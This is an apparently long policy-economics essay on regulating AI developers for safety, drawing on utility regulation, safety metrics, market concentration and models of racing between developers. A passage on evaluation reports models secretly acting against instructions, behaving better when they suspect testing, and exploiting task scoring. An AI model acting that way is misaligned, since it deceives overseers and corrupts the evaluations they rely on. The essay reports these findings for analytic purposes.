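P > (sharing rate × saving) − harm to the company = 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3

A penalty above £3 million is enough to deter the cut if the regulator always notices it. If the regulator notices only one cut in four, the penalty has to be four times as large, or more than £12 million. The penalty also has to be larger if the company keeps more of what it saves. If the company kept the full £10 million, the penalty would have to exceed £8 million even if the regulator always noticed the cut. At a sharing rate of 20%, the company would keep only £2 million and gain nothing from the cut. A regulator that can't detect such cuts could therefore lower the sharing rate, but the company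 would then make less effort to save money everywhere else.

A penalty just above £3 million stops this cut, but it doesn't make the company weigh every cut as society would. For that, the company should pay for the net harm its decision does to other people, which here is £15 million (£20 million of harm less the £5 million that customers save). The cut would then leave the company £12 million worse off, the same as society.

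Actual penalties for poor service vary a lot. According to Brown and Sappington, Hawaii's regulated utility pays nothing if its reliability stays within one standard deviation of its past level. If reliability falls further, it can lose up to 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) of return. Under Ofgem's scheme, distributors can lose up to 250 basis points. On £1 billion of shareholders' money, the maximum penalties are £2 million and £25 million a year. A penalty the size of Hawaii's would not deter the cut in the example even if the company were certain to incur it.

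Both schemes deal with ordinary power cuts, which happen often enough for a regulator to count. Penalties work less well against rare disasters. The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2019, facing billions of dollars in possible wildfire liabilities. A company that may go bankrupt anyway has little more to lose from a larger penalty. Brown and Sappington report that regulators often respond by ordering specific investments, such as burying cables, and compensating the utility for the cost.

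### What happened when regulators tightened incentives

Studies of electricity networks broadly support the multitask argument. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010), whose results Brown and Sappington summarise, studied American utilities from 1993 to 1999 and found longer power cuts under incentive regulation, but not where the regulator had included explicit financial penalties for poor service. One would expect this pattern if companies neglect service quality when they have no financial reason to maintain it, though regulators who add penalties may also be more careful in other ways.

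Penalties may achieve less than a simple comparison suggests. Malla's *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability* examines 62 American utilities from 1998 to 2011. Customers of utilities with enforceable quality standards went without power for an average of 108 minutes a year, 25% less than the 144 minutes at other utilities. After Malla controlled for the utilities' size, customer density, sales and underground cables, the standards reduced the time without power by just under 4%. They had no statistically significant effect on how often the power failed. Utilities with standards also spent more per customer on operations and maintenance, which is a plausible reason for the shorter outages. Even the 4% is uncertain, because this is a student paper and its method assumes that utilities with standards did not differ from the rest in some other way that affects reliability.

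*Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) covers telephone companies in the United States from 1991 to 2002. Under incentive regulation, companies installed new lines faster, received fewer fault reports and had more satisfied customers. But they kept fewer installation appointments and took longer to fix the problems customers reported.

None of these studies is about danger to life, but the evidence from nuclear power comes closer. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its staff look into whether financial pressure on utilities discouraged safety, according to its *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. The question arose again around 2000, when utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs,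 whereas the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept whatever they saved. This gave the new owners a stronger incentive to cut costs than most price caps do.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved at reactors after utilities sold them. Hausman compared the change at these reactors with the change over the same years at those the utilities kept, which removes trends common to both groups. The new owners had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also ran their reactors more, and other researchers put the rise in generation at 10 percentage points. The safety estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown, so Hausman has to assume that plants with fewer small problems are also less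 likely to have a disaster.

Her explanation is that safety had become profitable. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so each day of operation earns a lot of money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that makes $20 on each megawatt-hour would lose $480,000 a day if it stopped, or $14.4 million a month. An owner who sells at market prices bears that loss, whereas a utility that can pass its costs on to customers bears less of it. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the same effort kept the reactors both running and safe.

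The two goals were less aligned for the electricity networks. A network company saves money immediately by sending out fewer repair crews, and its customers can't switch to another network when the power fails. Without a penalty for long power cuts, customers bear most of the harm.

In October 2000 a train derailed on a badly cracked rail at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack, the private company that owned the network, knew about the cracking and had planned to replace the rail, but had not done so. It paid penalties when it delayed trains, and closing a line for repairs delays trains. It had no comparable payment for the condition of its rails, and had no complete register of them. This fits the multitask argument well, but a single accident isn't enough to establish that Railtrack's incentives were to blame, and the long decline in fatal train accidents in Britain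 continued after privatisation.

Hausman warns against reading her result as a case for leaving safety to the market. The mechanism requires a strict safety regulator that can shut down a dangerous plant, because otherwise the owner could keep earning money while taking risks. She adds that her results may not hold for a plant about to close, because an owner with few future profits to protect might skip some repairs. An AI developer running out of money could face the same temptation. For a financially healthy developer, the threat of a regulator suspending its best-selling model could create the same incentive that the threat of shutdown created for reactor owners, if the regulator could recognise danger before an accident.

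### Choosing a safety measure for AI

A conventional efficiency target would probably do more harm than good in AI. Competition already gives developers a reason to cut costs, and further pressure could lead them to cut safety work. But a regulator could set a similar target for risk. It would estimate the expected harm from a developer's models, require it to fall by X% a year, and pay or charge the developer for any difference from the target. The target should cover total harm rather than harm per use, because if the risk from each use falls by 20% while use doubles, total expected harm rises by 60%.

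The hard part is to find a measure that a developer can't improve more cheaply than it can improve safety.

The share of compute used for safety is the easiest of the likely candidates to calculate, but it is also easy to inflate. Suppose a developer uses 2% of its compute on safety and has to reach 5%. It could relabel another 3% that it already uses to make its products more reliable, without making any model safer. It could also shrink the total by moving other work to a partner company. If the target is a share of the compute held on a fixed date, it becomes a smaller share of the total as the developer adds chips. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then to work on controlling superhuman AI. Even if developers reported the share honestly, the target would favour methods that use a lot of compute over those that use hardly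 any, such as guarding model weights or delaying a release, much as rate-of-return regulation favours expensive equipment.

Evaluation results are closer to what the regulator cares about, but a developer can game them by training a model on the test questions, or by testing many versions and reporting the best. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 4% of cases and passes if it does so at most twice in 100 trials. It has a 23% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests five equally dangerous versions, the chance that at least one passes is 73%.

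A model may also distort its test results without any help from its developer. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published results of training meant to stop models from secretly acting against instructions. In OpenAI's o3, the training reduced such behaviour in tests from 13% of cases to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning sometimes included statements that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better in those cases, so part of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory. Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't fully solve this, because a model can recognise a test it hasn't seen before.

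Models also exploit the way tests are scored. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 had done so in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, and METR was still reporting such exploits in June 2026. Cheating on these tests of ability makes a model look more capable and, if anything, more dangerous, but the same skill would make it look safer than it is in a test that awards points for safe behaviour. Paying developers for high scores would give them less reason to look for the cheating.

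Counting incidents avoids relying on artificial tests, but the count depends on how an incident is defined. Malla found that most American utilities count a power cut only after five minutes, while a few start at one or two, and that most exclude cuts during major storms. An AI developer could similarly classify an attempted break-in by its model as a software fault, or find fewer incidents by monitoring less.

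A penalty for each incident would also discourage the reporting that the new state laws require. If a reported incident costs the developer $1 million and the regulator uncovers one hidden incident in five, the developer saves money on average by hiding it unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $5 million. For the worst harms, a clean record is also weak evidence of safety. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, compared with 99.5% for a developer that is ten times safer.

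The remaining option is for a third party to estimate the risk. British energy regulation uses a similar estimate for worn-out equipment. Reckon describes a measure that multiplies each asset's probability of failure by the cost of that failure in pounds, then adds up the results for all transformers and other assets. Each company has a target for the total at the end of the price control. If it misses the target by more than 5% without good reason, Ofgem takes back the money for the missing work beyond that margin, plus a penalty of 2.5% of that sum.

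The measure directly addresses the neglect that worried the water companies, but it has weaknesses that an AI version would share. For electricity distributors it excludes all underground assets, so a company can let its buried cables deteriorate without missing the target. The companies proposed their own targets, and Ofgem accepted them. A penalty of 2.5% is also small if Ofgem often fails to recognise a bad excuse. Reckon could not tell whether the measure would fully capture the long-term effects of repairing equipment instead of replacing it.

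Ofgem has inspections and long experience of how equipment ages, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so honest experts' estimates of their probability could differ by a factor of a hundred. For an accident that would cost $50 billion, a yearly probability of 0.01% means an expected harm of $5 million a year, and a probability of 1% means $500 million. If developers choose and pay their own estimators, they will tend to hire those who give lower figures. The regulator should therefore assign the estimators, pay them from a common fund and give them access to records of how people use the models.

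Third-party estimates are probably the best basis for a target, because an estimator can consider the other three measures together and notice when a developer has manipulated one of them. But the estimates are too uncertain to justify large payments. A workable scheme would base modest rewards and charges on the estimate and reserve heavy penalties for conduct that inspectors can establish, such as hiding an incident or submitting a different model from the one on sale. The regulator would investigate bad test results but would not reward good ones on their own. It would also exclude safety spending from any cost target.

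The ratchet effect would still give developers a reason to hold back some of their easier improvements for later targets. People would then go on bearing a risk that the developer already knew how to reduce, whereas holding back improvements to water pipes delays a saving.

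## What changes when the regulated firms compete

Regulators developed price reviews and efficiency targets for companies such as water suppliers, whose household customers cannot switch to a competitor. Businesses can usually move their work from one AI developer to another, and much of a price review stops working when customers have that choice.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A price regulator needs to know whether customers have other suppliers, and whether they will still have them in a few years. It can't rely on costs alone. By that measure, frontier AI looks like a natural monopoly, because if a model costs $1 billion to train and little to run, two developers that train similar models spend $1 billion more than one would. But most software and feature films have the same cost structure, and regulators don't control their prices as they do the price of water.

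Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, and that developers might need regulation like that of public utilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead at the time. Their revision fourteen months later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), described fierce competition. Sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4. In a ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers, the top model had an expected win rate of only 55% against the second. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

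Korinek and Vipra still worried about the longer term. Spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year, and the more a model costs, the fewer developers a market of a given size can support. Suppose a lone developer could earn $20 billion a year before training costs. Competition lowers prices, so two developers would earn $8.9 billion each, three $5 billion and four $3.2 billion. If each has to spend $4 billion a year on training, the market can support three. If training costs triple to $12 billion and nothing else changes, it can support only one. If the market triples too, it can support three again. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

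Feedback could also tip the market towards one developer. In the theoretical model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), this happens once user data improves an AI model fast enough relative to how quickly the data goes stale. Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data is so important, since most improvements come from elsewhere, and a laggard can catch up if extra data soon stops helping. They also describe a more worrying possibility, in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster and pulls steadily further ahead.

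So far the lead in AI ability has changed often. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of ability, finds that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks. The median is counted per model, so a developer that overtakes its own earlier model may shorten it even if no rival has caught up. The index also measures ability rather than sales, and users can be slow to switch.

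Customers who don't need the best model have even more choice. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

Prices have also fallen quickly. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months after GPT-4's release, according to Korinek and Vipra, which is a fall of at least 78% a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* treats falling prices as a sign of both competition and greater efficiency. Efficiency alone could explain some of the fall, because even a monopolist usually passes on part of a cost saving. Better evidence of competition is that, according to many observers, the leading developers' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running their models. Economists call the extreme case Bertrand competition,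 in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer.

The market for chips is much more concentrated than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors most developers use to train their models. That figure leaves out the specialised chips that Google makes for itself. Amazon and Microsoft were also designing their own.

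Cloud companies, which rent out data centres, need a great deal of capital, as water companies do, but they lack a local monopoly because customers can send work to a data centre hundreds of miles away. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* recommends looking separately at chips, cloud, models and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find concentration within some of these layers and across them. Google, for example, makes chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells applications. Such a company could charge rival developers more for computing or give them worse access.

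That may be a good reason for competition authorities to act, or for a rule that cloud companies must treat developers equally, but it doesn't give any model developer captive customers. For now, the market for frontier models is an oligopoly, with a few competing sellers, and a price regulator should treat it as one. The case for price control would be much stronger if a single developer pulled well ahead and stayed there.

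### A price review without captive customers

Littlechild and the economist Michael Beesley wrote in 1983 that RPI − X "'holds the fort' until competition arrives", and they thought it inappropriate where they expected no competition. In *RPI-X, competition as a rivalrous discovery process, and customer engagement*, Littlechild (2014) explains that BT's cap covered only the services where it had most market power and was least likely to face competition soon. The communications regulator removed the last of BT's original retail cap in 2006, after 22 years. In *The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in the United Kingdom*, Beesley and Littlechild (1989) thought the case for RPI − X was weakest for gas and electricity grids, yet grids are among the industries where price controls derived from it have lasted.

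A regulator can use a test of market power to decide when to stop regulating a firm. Under a 2012 British law, the Civil Aviation Authority may regulate an airport only if the airport has market power. The authority first found that Stansted had it, but reversed that finding after the airport signed voluntary agreements with airlines. AI developers would probably not meet a similar test today, so they would not face price control.

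If a regulator capped their prices anyway, the cap would soon be irrelevant. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a given amount of text and the regulator caps the price at that level. With inflation at 3% and X at 3%, the cap is still $10 a year later. If the market price falls by 78%, as OpenAI's did, customers pay $2.20 and the cap has no effect. The regulator could choose a much larger X, but it would have to guess the speed of technical progress. Dan Elliott, founder of the consultancy Frontier Economics, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Regulators and growth* (2025) inquiry that economic regulators are "players in small margins" and struggle with big, risky innovations.

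A price cap below the market price would bind, but it would reduce the money developers could spend on safety and could attract more customers than their chips can serve. Vipra and Korinek, who were sympathetic to utility-style regulation, conceded that regulators may not know a developer's costs and that these change rapidly.

An allowance for safety has a different weakness, which is that the developer might not be able to collect it. When Ofwat adds £10 million to a water company's allowed revenue, the company can collect that money from its customers. If an AI regulator let a developer collect an extra $10 million, customers could avoid paying by moving to a rival. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) describes a similar difference among American electricity customers. Households have nowhere else to go, but large industrial users can negotiate their own contracts, switch suppliers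 or threaten to relocate. AI customers are more like the industrial users because they can switch developers.

Competition would damage the regulated asset base most. A utility can borrow against it because customers will go on paying for decades. American utilities have captive customers and little risk of falling demand, and still get an authorised return of around 9.7%, according to Phenomenal World. Suppose a regulator puts a $1 billion model on a developer's asset base, to be recovered over five years with a return of 10%. In the first year, customers are supposed to pay $200 million in depreciation and $100 million as a return. If a free open-weight model matches it after four months, customers will stop paying, and more than $900 million will remain on the regulator's books with nobody obliged to pay it. The government could guarantee the money, but taxpayers would then pay for every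 model that failed to sell.

Developers also have little need of a sharing rate to make them efficient, because they already keep any cost saving until rivals match it.

Everything in the price review that doesn't depend on customers' bills carries over. A regulator can still demand business plans and cost data, compare developers, announce charges and rewards in advance for a fixed period, and let developers appeal. But it has to pay the rewards itself or raise the money through a charge. It also needs to know what avoiding harm is worth. Elliott told the Lords committee that the public seems to put a higher value on avoiding personal harm than economists calculate, and that regulators therefore need political guidance on that value. This guidance could matter more than any refinement of the formula when rewards depend on preventing deaths.

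### How much of a cost developers can pass on

Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that ends up in the price, and it depends on how many competitors face the same increase. The simplest model that shows this is the one Augustin Cournot published in 1838, in which firms selling identical products each choose how much to sell.

Suppose three developers each have a cost of $8 per unit, where a unit is some fixed amount of AI use. Customers buy 20 − P billion units a year at a price of P dollars. If a developer sells another billion units, the price falls by $1 on everything it sells. It therefore stops expanding when its profit per unit, P − c, equals its sales *q* in billions:

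*q* = P − c

Adding this up for all *n* developers and setting total sales equal to demand gives the price:

P = (20 + sum of all developers' unit costs) / (*n* + 1)

Without any charge, the price is (20 + 24) / 4, or $11, and each developer sells 3 billion units. If all three pay another $1 per unit, the sum of their unit costs rises by $3 and the price rises by a quarter of that, or $0.75. If only one pays, the price rises by $0.25.

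| | No charge | All three pay $1 | One pays $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $11.00 | $11.75 | $11.25 |
| Sales of a developer that pays (billion units) | – | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Sales of a developer that doesn't pay (billion units) | 3.00 | – | 3.25 |
| Profit of a developer that pays | – | $7.56 billion | $5.06 billion |
| Profit of a developer that doesn't pay | $9.00 billion | – | $10.56 billion |

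When only one developer pays the charge, its sales fall by 0.75 billion units, three times as much as when all developers pay it. It loses 44% of its profit instead of 16%, and its rivals gain.

The gap between how much of a shared cost and how much of an individual cost developers can pass on widens with more competitors. Ten developers would pass on 91% of a common cost, but one of the ten could pass on only 9% of a cost it faced alone. These figures assume linear demand and interchangeable models. A developer with a distinctive product can pass on more of its own cost. Under Bertrand competition with identical products, a common charge raises the price by its full amount, but a developer charged alone would lose all its customers if it tried to pass on any of the charge.

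The effect of a safety cost also depends on whether it rises with use. Monitoring costs more as people use a model more, so a developer can pass some of the expense on to customers. Alignment research and tests before release cost the same however many people use the model. In the example, a fixed safety programme of $1 billion a year wouldn't change any developer's price or sales. It would lower the profit of each developer that paid for it from $9 billion to $8 billion. A requirement to fund such work therefore wouldn't immediately drive customers to exempt rivals, but it would leave the developer with $1 billion less for its next model. If the cost made a developer leave the market, the remaining developers could raise their prices.

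A charge on use should therefore apply to every serious rival. If it covers only two of the three developers, the price rises by $0.50, those two each sell 0.5 billion fewer units and the exempt one sells 0.5 billion more. A partial charge can even increase total harm. If only one developer pays, it sells 0.75 billion fewer units and the other two together sell 0.5 billion more, so harm rises if a unit from the exempt developers is more than one and a half times as harmful as a unit from the one that pays.

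One country would find it difficult to achieve full coverage. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, so an American charge on American developers would send some customers abroad. The lag would limit this loss, since customers who need the latest abilities can't switch to a model that is several months behind. A small charge would probably lose few of these customers, but a large one would give people with simpler tasks a good reason to switch. A country could charge for all use by its residents, wherever the developer is based, but it would still have trouble charging for downloaded models, because users can run them without buying anything more from the developer.

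### Yardstick competition

Regulators of local monopolies found a way to make companies compete even though their customers could not choose between them. The economist Andrei Shleifer set out the theory in 1985 and called it yardstick competition. The regulator sets each company's price equal to the average cost per unit of the others:

pᵢ = (sum of cⱼ over all companies *j* other than *i*) / (*n* − 1)

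The regulator sets each company's price at the average cost of the others and also pays it a fixed sum equal to the average that the others spent on finding savings. Suppose four water companies have costs of £90, £95, £100 and £115 per customer. A fifth may charge their average, £100. If it cuts its own cost from £100 to £90, its price stays at £100 and it keeps the whole £10. The ratchet effect disappears because the company's own cost is never used to set its price, so the regulator does not take the saving away at a later review.

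Each company invests in savings until the last pound it spends returns just one pound. If the companies are alike, they all make the same choice, their prices equal their costs, and customers get the benefit of full effort without paying an information rent. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance what an efficient company would spend, but it must let a company that falls behind make losses, which would be hard for a water regulator that has to maintain supply.

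Littlechild had proposed a rougher version for water. He says he wanted the same X for all ten regional authorities, partly because it would force them to compete on efficiency and make it harder for any one of them to capture the regulator. The government decided that the authorities' costs and investment needs differed too much and set a separate X for each.

For AI, a regulator could compare estimated harm instead of cost and pay each developer the difference between the others' average and its own result:

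payment to developer *i* = average harm of the others − harm of developer *i*

Suppose independent estimators put the expected yearly harm from five developers at $40 million, $50 million, $60 million, $70 million and $80 million. The safest developer receives $25 million because its expected harm is that far below the other four's average of $65 million. The most dangerous developer pays $25 million because its expected harm is that far above the other four's average of $55 million. The payments add up to zero, so the scheme needs no public money. If a new technique raises every developer's expected harm by the same amount, nobody's payment changes, so the regulator would not have to predict how risk will develop.

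Unfortunately it would also reward developers for agreeing to do nothing. Suppose each of the five could prevent $50 million of harm by spending $20 million. If all of them do so, their payments stay the same and each is $20 million worse off. If all of them refuse, the public suffers another $250 million of harm. A developer that broke the agreement would gain $30 million in the first year, but once the others followed, it would be spending $20 million a year without being paid any more. After two more years it would be $10 million worse off than if it had kept to the agreement. Secret agreements are easier to maintain among five companies than among fifty, and these companies are connected. Alphabet owns one developer and has invested in another, Anthropic, as Korinek and Vipra record. Developers also have good reasons to discuss safety with one another, which would make a harmful agreement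 harder to recognise.

The developers also differ greatly. One sells mainly to programmers, another runs a chatbot for the public and a third gives its models away. Comparing them doesn't weaken the reward for extra safety, because each still gains $1 for every dollar of harm it prevents. But a developer with many users could pay large sums every year however careful it was, while a tiny one would collect money for being small. Dividing harm by the number of users would correct for size, but it would also remove the reason to limit a dangerous use. And there are too few developers for a regulator to adjust statistically for users, tasks and openness at once.

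The most serious objection for AI is that the scheme could discourage developers from sharing safety research. Suppose the safest developer finds a technique that would reduce harm at each of the other four by $10 million. If it publishes the technique, the others' average falls by $10 million, and so does the payment it receives. The public gains $40 million, but the developer loses $10 million. Without the scheme, sharing might have cost it nothing. The developer would also profit whenever rivals became less safe, so it might hesitate to warn them of a flaw in their models, or try harder to hire away their safety staff.

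Littlechild noticed a related problem with the early settlements that British regulators offered for good business plans. Regulators expected the other companies to match the best plan. The company that submitted it got a tougher target than it might otherwise have had, so next time it could do better to let another company settle first. Shleifer's formula avoids this by leaving a company's own result out of its target, but it still penalizes a company for helping others.

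A regulator could cancel that penalty by paying for published findings, though it would have to estimate how much harm each one prevented. A simpler scheme would charge each developer for its own estimated harm and use the comparison only to learn what is achievable. Developers would still earn the same reward for preventing another dollar of harm, and they would lose nothing under the scheme by helping their rivals.

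## How racing between developers affects safety spending

Developers compete on time as well as on price. If customers and investors flock to whoever first builds a far more capable model, a $10 million safety test that delays the model by a month may cost the developer much more than that in lost sales and investment. Several economists modelled this kind of race in 2026. They agree that competition can make developers neglect dangers they share, but disagree on whether developers could slow down voluntarily.

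### A race with a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much faster developers go when they race than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer divides its compute between capability research (which makes its models stronger), safety research and serving customers. It chooses one share for capability research and keeps to it throughout. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The developer does not consider revenue from customers when choosing its capability share.

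A developer that puts 50% of its compute into capability research finishes the takeoff period in 18 months. At 25%, it finishes only about four months later. One reason is that half the compute does more than half the work. Another is that every developer's compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

The danger is that a developer loses control of a model or the model fails catastrophically. This danger grows with the model's capability and with how fast that capability is rising, and it shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. Delay allows more time for safety research, but it also exposes the world for longer to models that are already dangerous. In the baseline, the extra research reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure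 increases it, so delay makes everyone safer.

A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stood to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a business worth B and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. The parameter κ measures how much finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

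### When a developer accepts a month's delay

Suppose *N* developers are equally far along and one of them considers finishing a month later. Let *V* be the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise if they all finished a month later. If that chance is 25% and *V* is 8%, the delay would raise it to about 27%.

The delay has three effects on what the developer can expect to gain:

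- Its own research causes only one *N*th of the danger, so its chance of surviving to collect anything rises by V/*N*.
- It collects a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate *r*.
- Its chance of the prize, 1/*N*, falls by κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). As a fraction of everything the developer expects to gain, this loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of the total value at stake for all developers, or Π/(Π + *N*B).

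The developer accepts the delay if the gain in safety is at least as large as the two losses. Multiplying through by *N* gives the condition:

V ≥ *N*r + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan's baseline has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a prize worth half the total. These values give a threshold of 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

A common rule would delay all three developers together. The chance of survival would rise by the full V and no developer would fall behind the others, so they would jointly accept any month's delay with a V of at least *r*, or 0.25%. A racing developer requires 33 times as much extra safety before it will wait a month.

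With *N* = 1, the formula also leaves only *r*. A sole developer has no rivals and bears all the danger that falls on the industry, but it still ignores harm to outsiders. Suppose it expects to gain $5 trillion and outsiders have $50 trillion at stake. A month's delay that improves the chance of survival by 0.1% is worth $5 billion to the developer and costs it $12.5 billion, so it won't delay. The same delay would be worth $50 billion to outsiders. Society as a whole would gain unless outsiders lost more than $42.5 billion by getting useful technology a month later. Merging the developers into one would therefore end the race, but the merged developer would still not be careful enough.

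### What the model predicts

In the baseline, V is small when developers go slowly and grows as they speed up. Each developer therefore speeds up until V reaches its threshold, so a higher threshold means a faster race.

| Gan's baseline | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
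| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. Developers still finish in 69 months because their compute grows about 2,900-fold in that time, so the 0.06% they use to improve their models eventually exceeds all the compute they started with. Companies seem unlikely to keep doubling their compute for almost six years while using so little of it for capability research. The version with a 12-month limit is more plausible, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

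Adding developers makes the race faster because each has more rivals to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the danger. The threshold is 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, developers may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers.

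Restraint by one developer achieves much less than the common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of the business, and by speeding up if the prize is small. The baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

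Raising safety spending also reduces risk much less when developers are free to race. In the model, if a regulator raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would bring it down to 4.1%. Delay reduces risk less when AI systems are safer, so racing developers respond by going faster. In this case they put all of their remaining compute, 75%, into capability research and leave none for serving customers. Real developers need customers' money, so the model probably exaggerates this response, but its direction is plausible and matters for any rule that sets a minimum for safety spending without limiting speed.

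Publishing research could slow the race. If every developer released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each developer's research would speed up all the others and increase the danger the whole industry poses. Gan finds that developers would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, however, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

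### Which remedy works, and how far to trust the numbers

Racing developers go too fast because speed wins the prize and because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates for the industry. In the baseline, removing the prize for speed would close 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Keeping the prize but making each developer count all the danger it creates would close 61%.

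A charge for expected harm is meant to achieve the second remedy, and it could also cover harm to outsiders. Suppose three developers share the $5 trillion stake from the earlier example equally, and each pays for the expected harm that its research does to everyone else. Each would then treat a catastrophe as a loss of $55 trillion, 33 times its own stake. Its threshold would fall from 8.3% to 0.25%, the same as under the common rule. This calculation uses Gan's formula but is not one of the paper's results. But even at the slow pace, where each developer causes about a 2% chance of catastrophe, each would owe around $1.1 trillion, most of what it hoped to gain. To set the charge, the regulator would also have to know the probability of catastrophe that each developer causes.

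The baseline is a scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of κ so that three racing developers would spend 50% of their compute on capability research, so it isn't evidence about AI markets. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be to explain a race that fast, but it can't show that developers race for a prize.

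Gan also repeats the calculations for a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing threshold is then 1.7% a month, about seven times that of the common rule, and the common rule reduces risk to 3.8%. The ranking of the two remedies reverses, because making developers count their own danger in full would close 80% of the gap, while removing the prize would close 69%. Charges for harm therefore look relatively better if the danger is moderate.

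If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the neglect of shared danger would be enough to push developers past 50% in the model, even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed race.

The results also depend on the assumptions that developers can't change their speed once they have chosen it and can't choose their own safety share. Safety knowledge is assumed to depend on time and on the share of compute spent on safety, but not on the total amount of compute. All these numbers come from one unreviewed working paper. The argument that a shared danger and a private prize both encourage speed is much better established than any of them.

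### Rivals who can respond

Developers in Gan's model choose their speed once, so none can respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two developers that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a developer at full speed. A catastrophe that ends both developers' profits becomes possible only once the leading model goes beyond what safety research can handle.

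Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a developer's profit by 10% and lowers its rival's by 5%, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both developers race instead of developing only as fast as safety advances, each one's profit grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster. They will race if the yearly chance of catastrophe from racing is below 2.5%. A developer that expects its rival to race would give up 5 percentage points of growth by slowing down, so it will slow down only if that chance is above 5%.

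Between 2.5% and 5%, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Both will go slowly if each expects the other to match its restraint, but both will race if each expects the other to race, even though both would be better off going slowly. A government might then need only to convince each developer that the other will respond in kind, for example by publishing reliable information about both, and would not have to pay either of them to wait.

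The thresholds fall as safety research speeds up, because staying safe then requires less of a slowdown. Public funding for safety research could therefore encourage restraint. In Gan's model, however, more productive safety research makes developers race faster, which offsets about 30% of the gain. The results differ because developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can avoid all risk by not outpacing safety research, while those in Gan's can only reduce it. Nobody knows whether a completely safe pace exists, so it would be unwise to assume that better safety research will slow the race.

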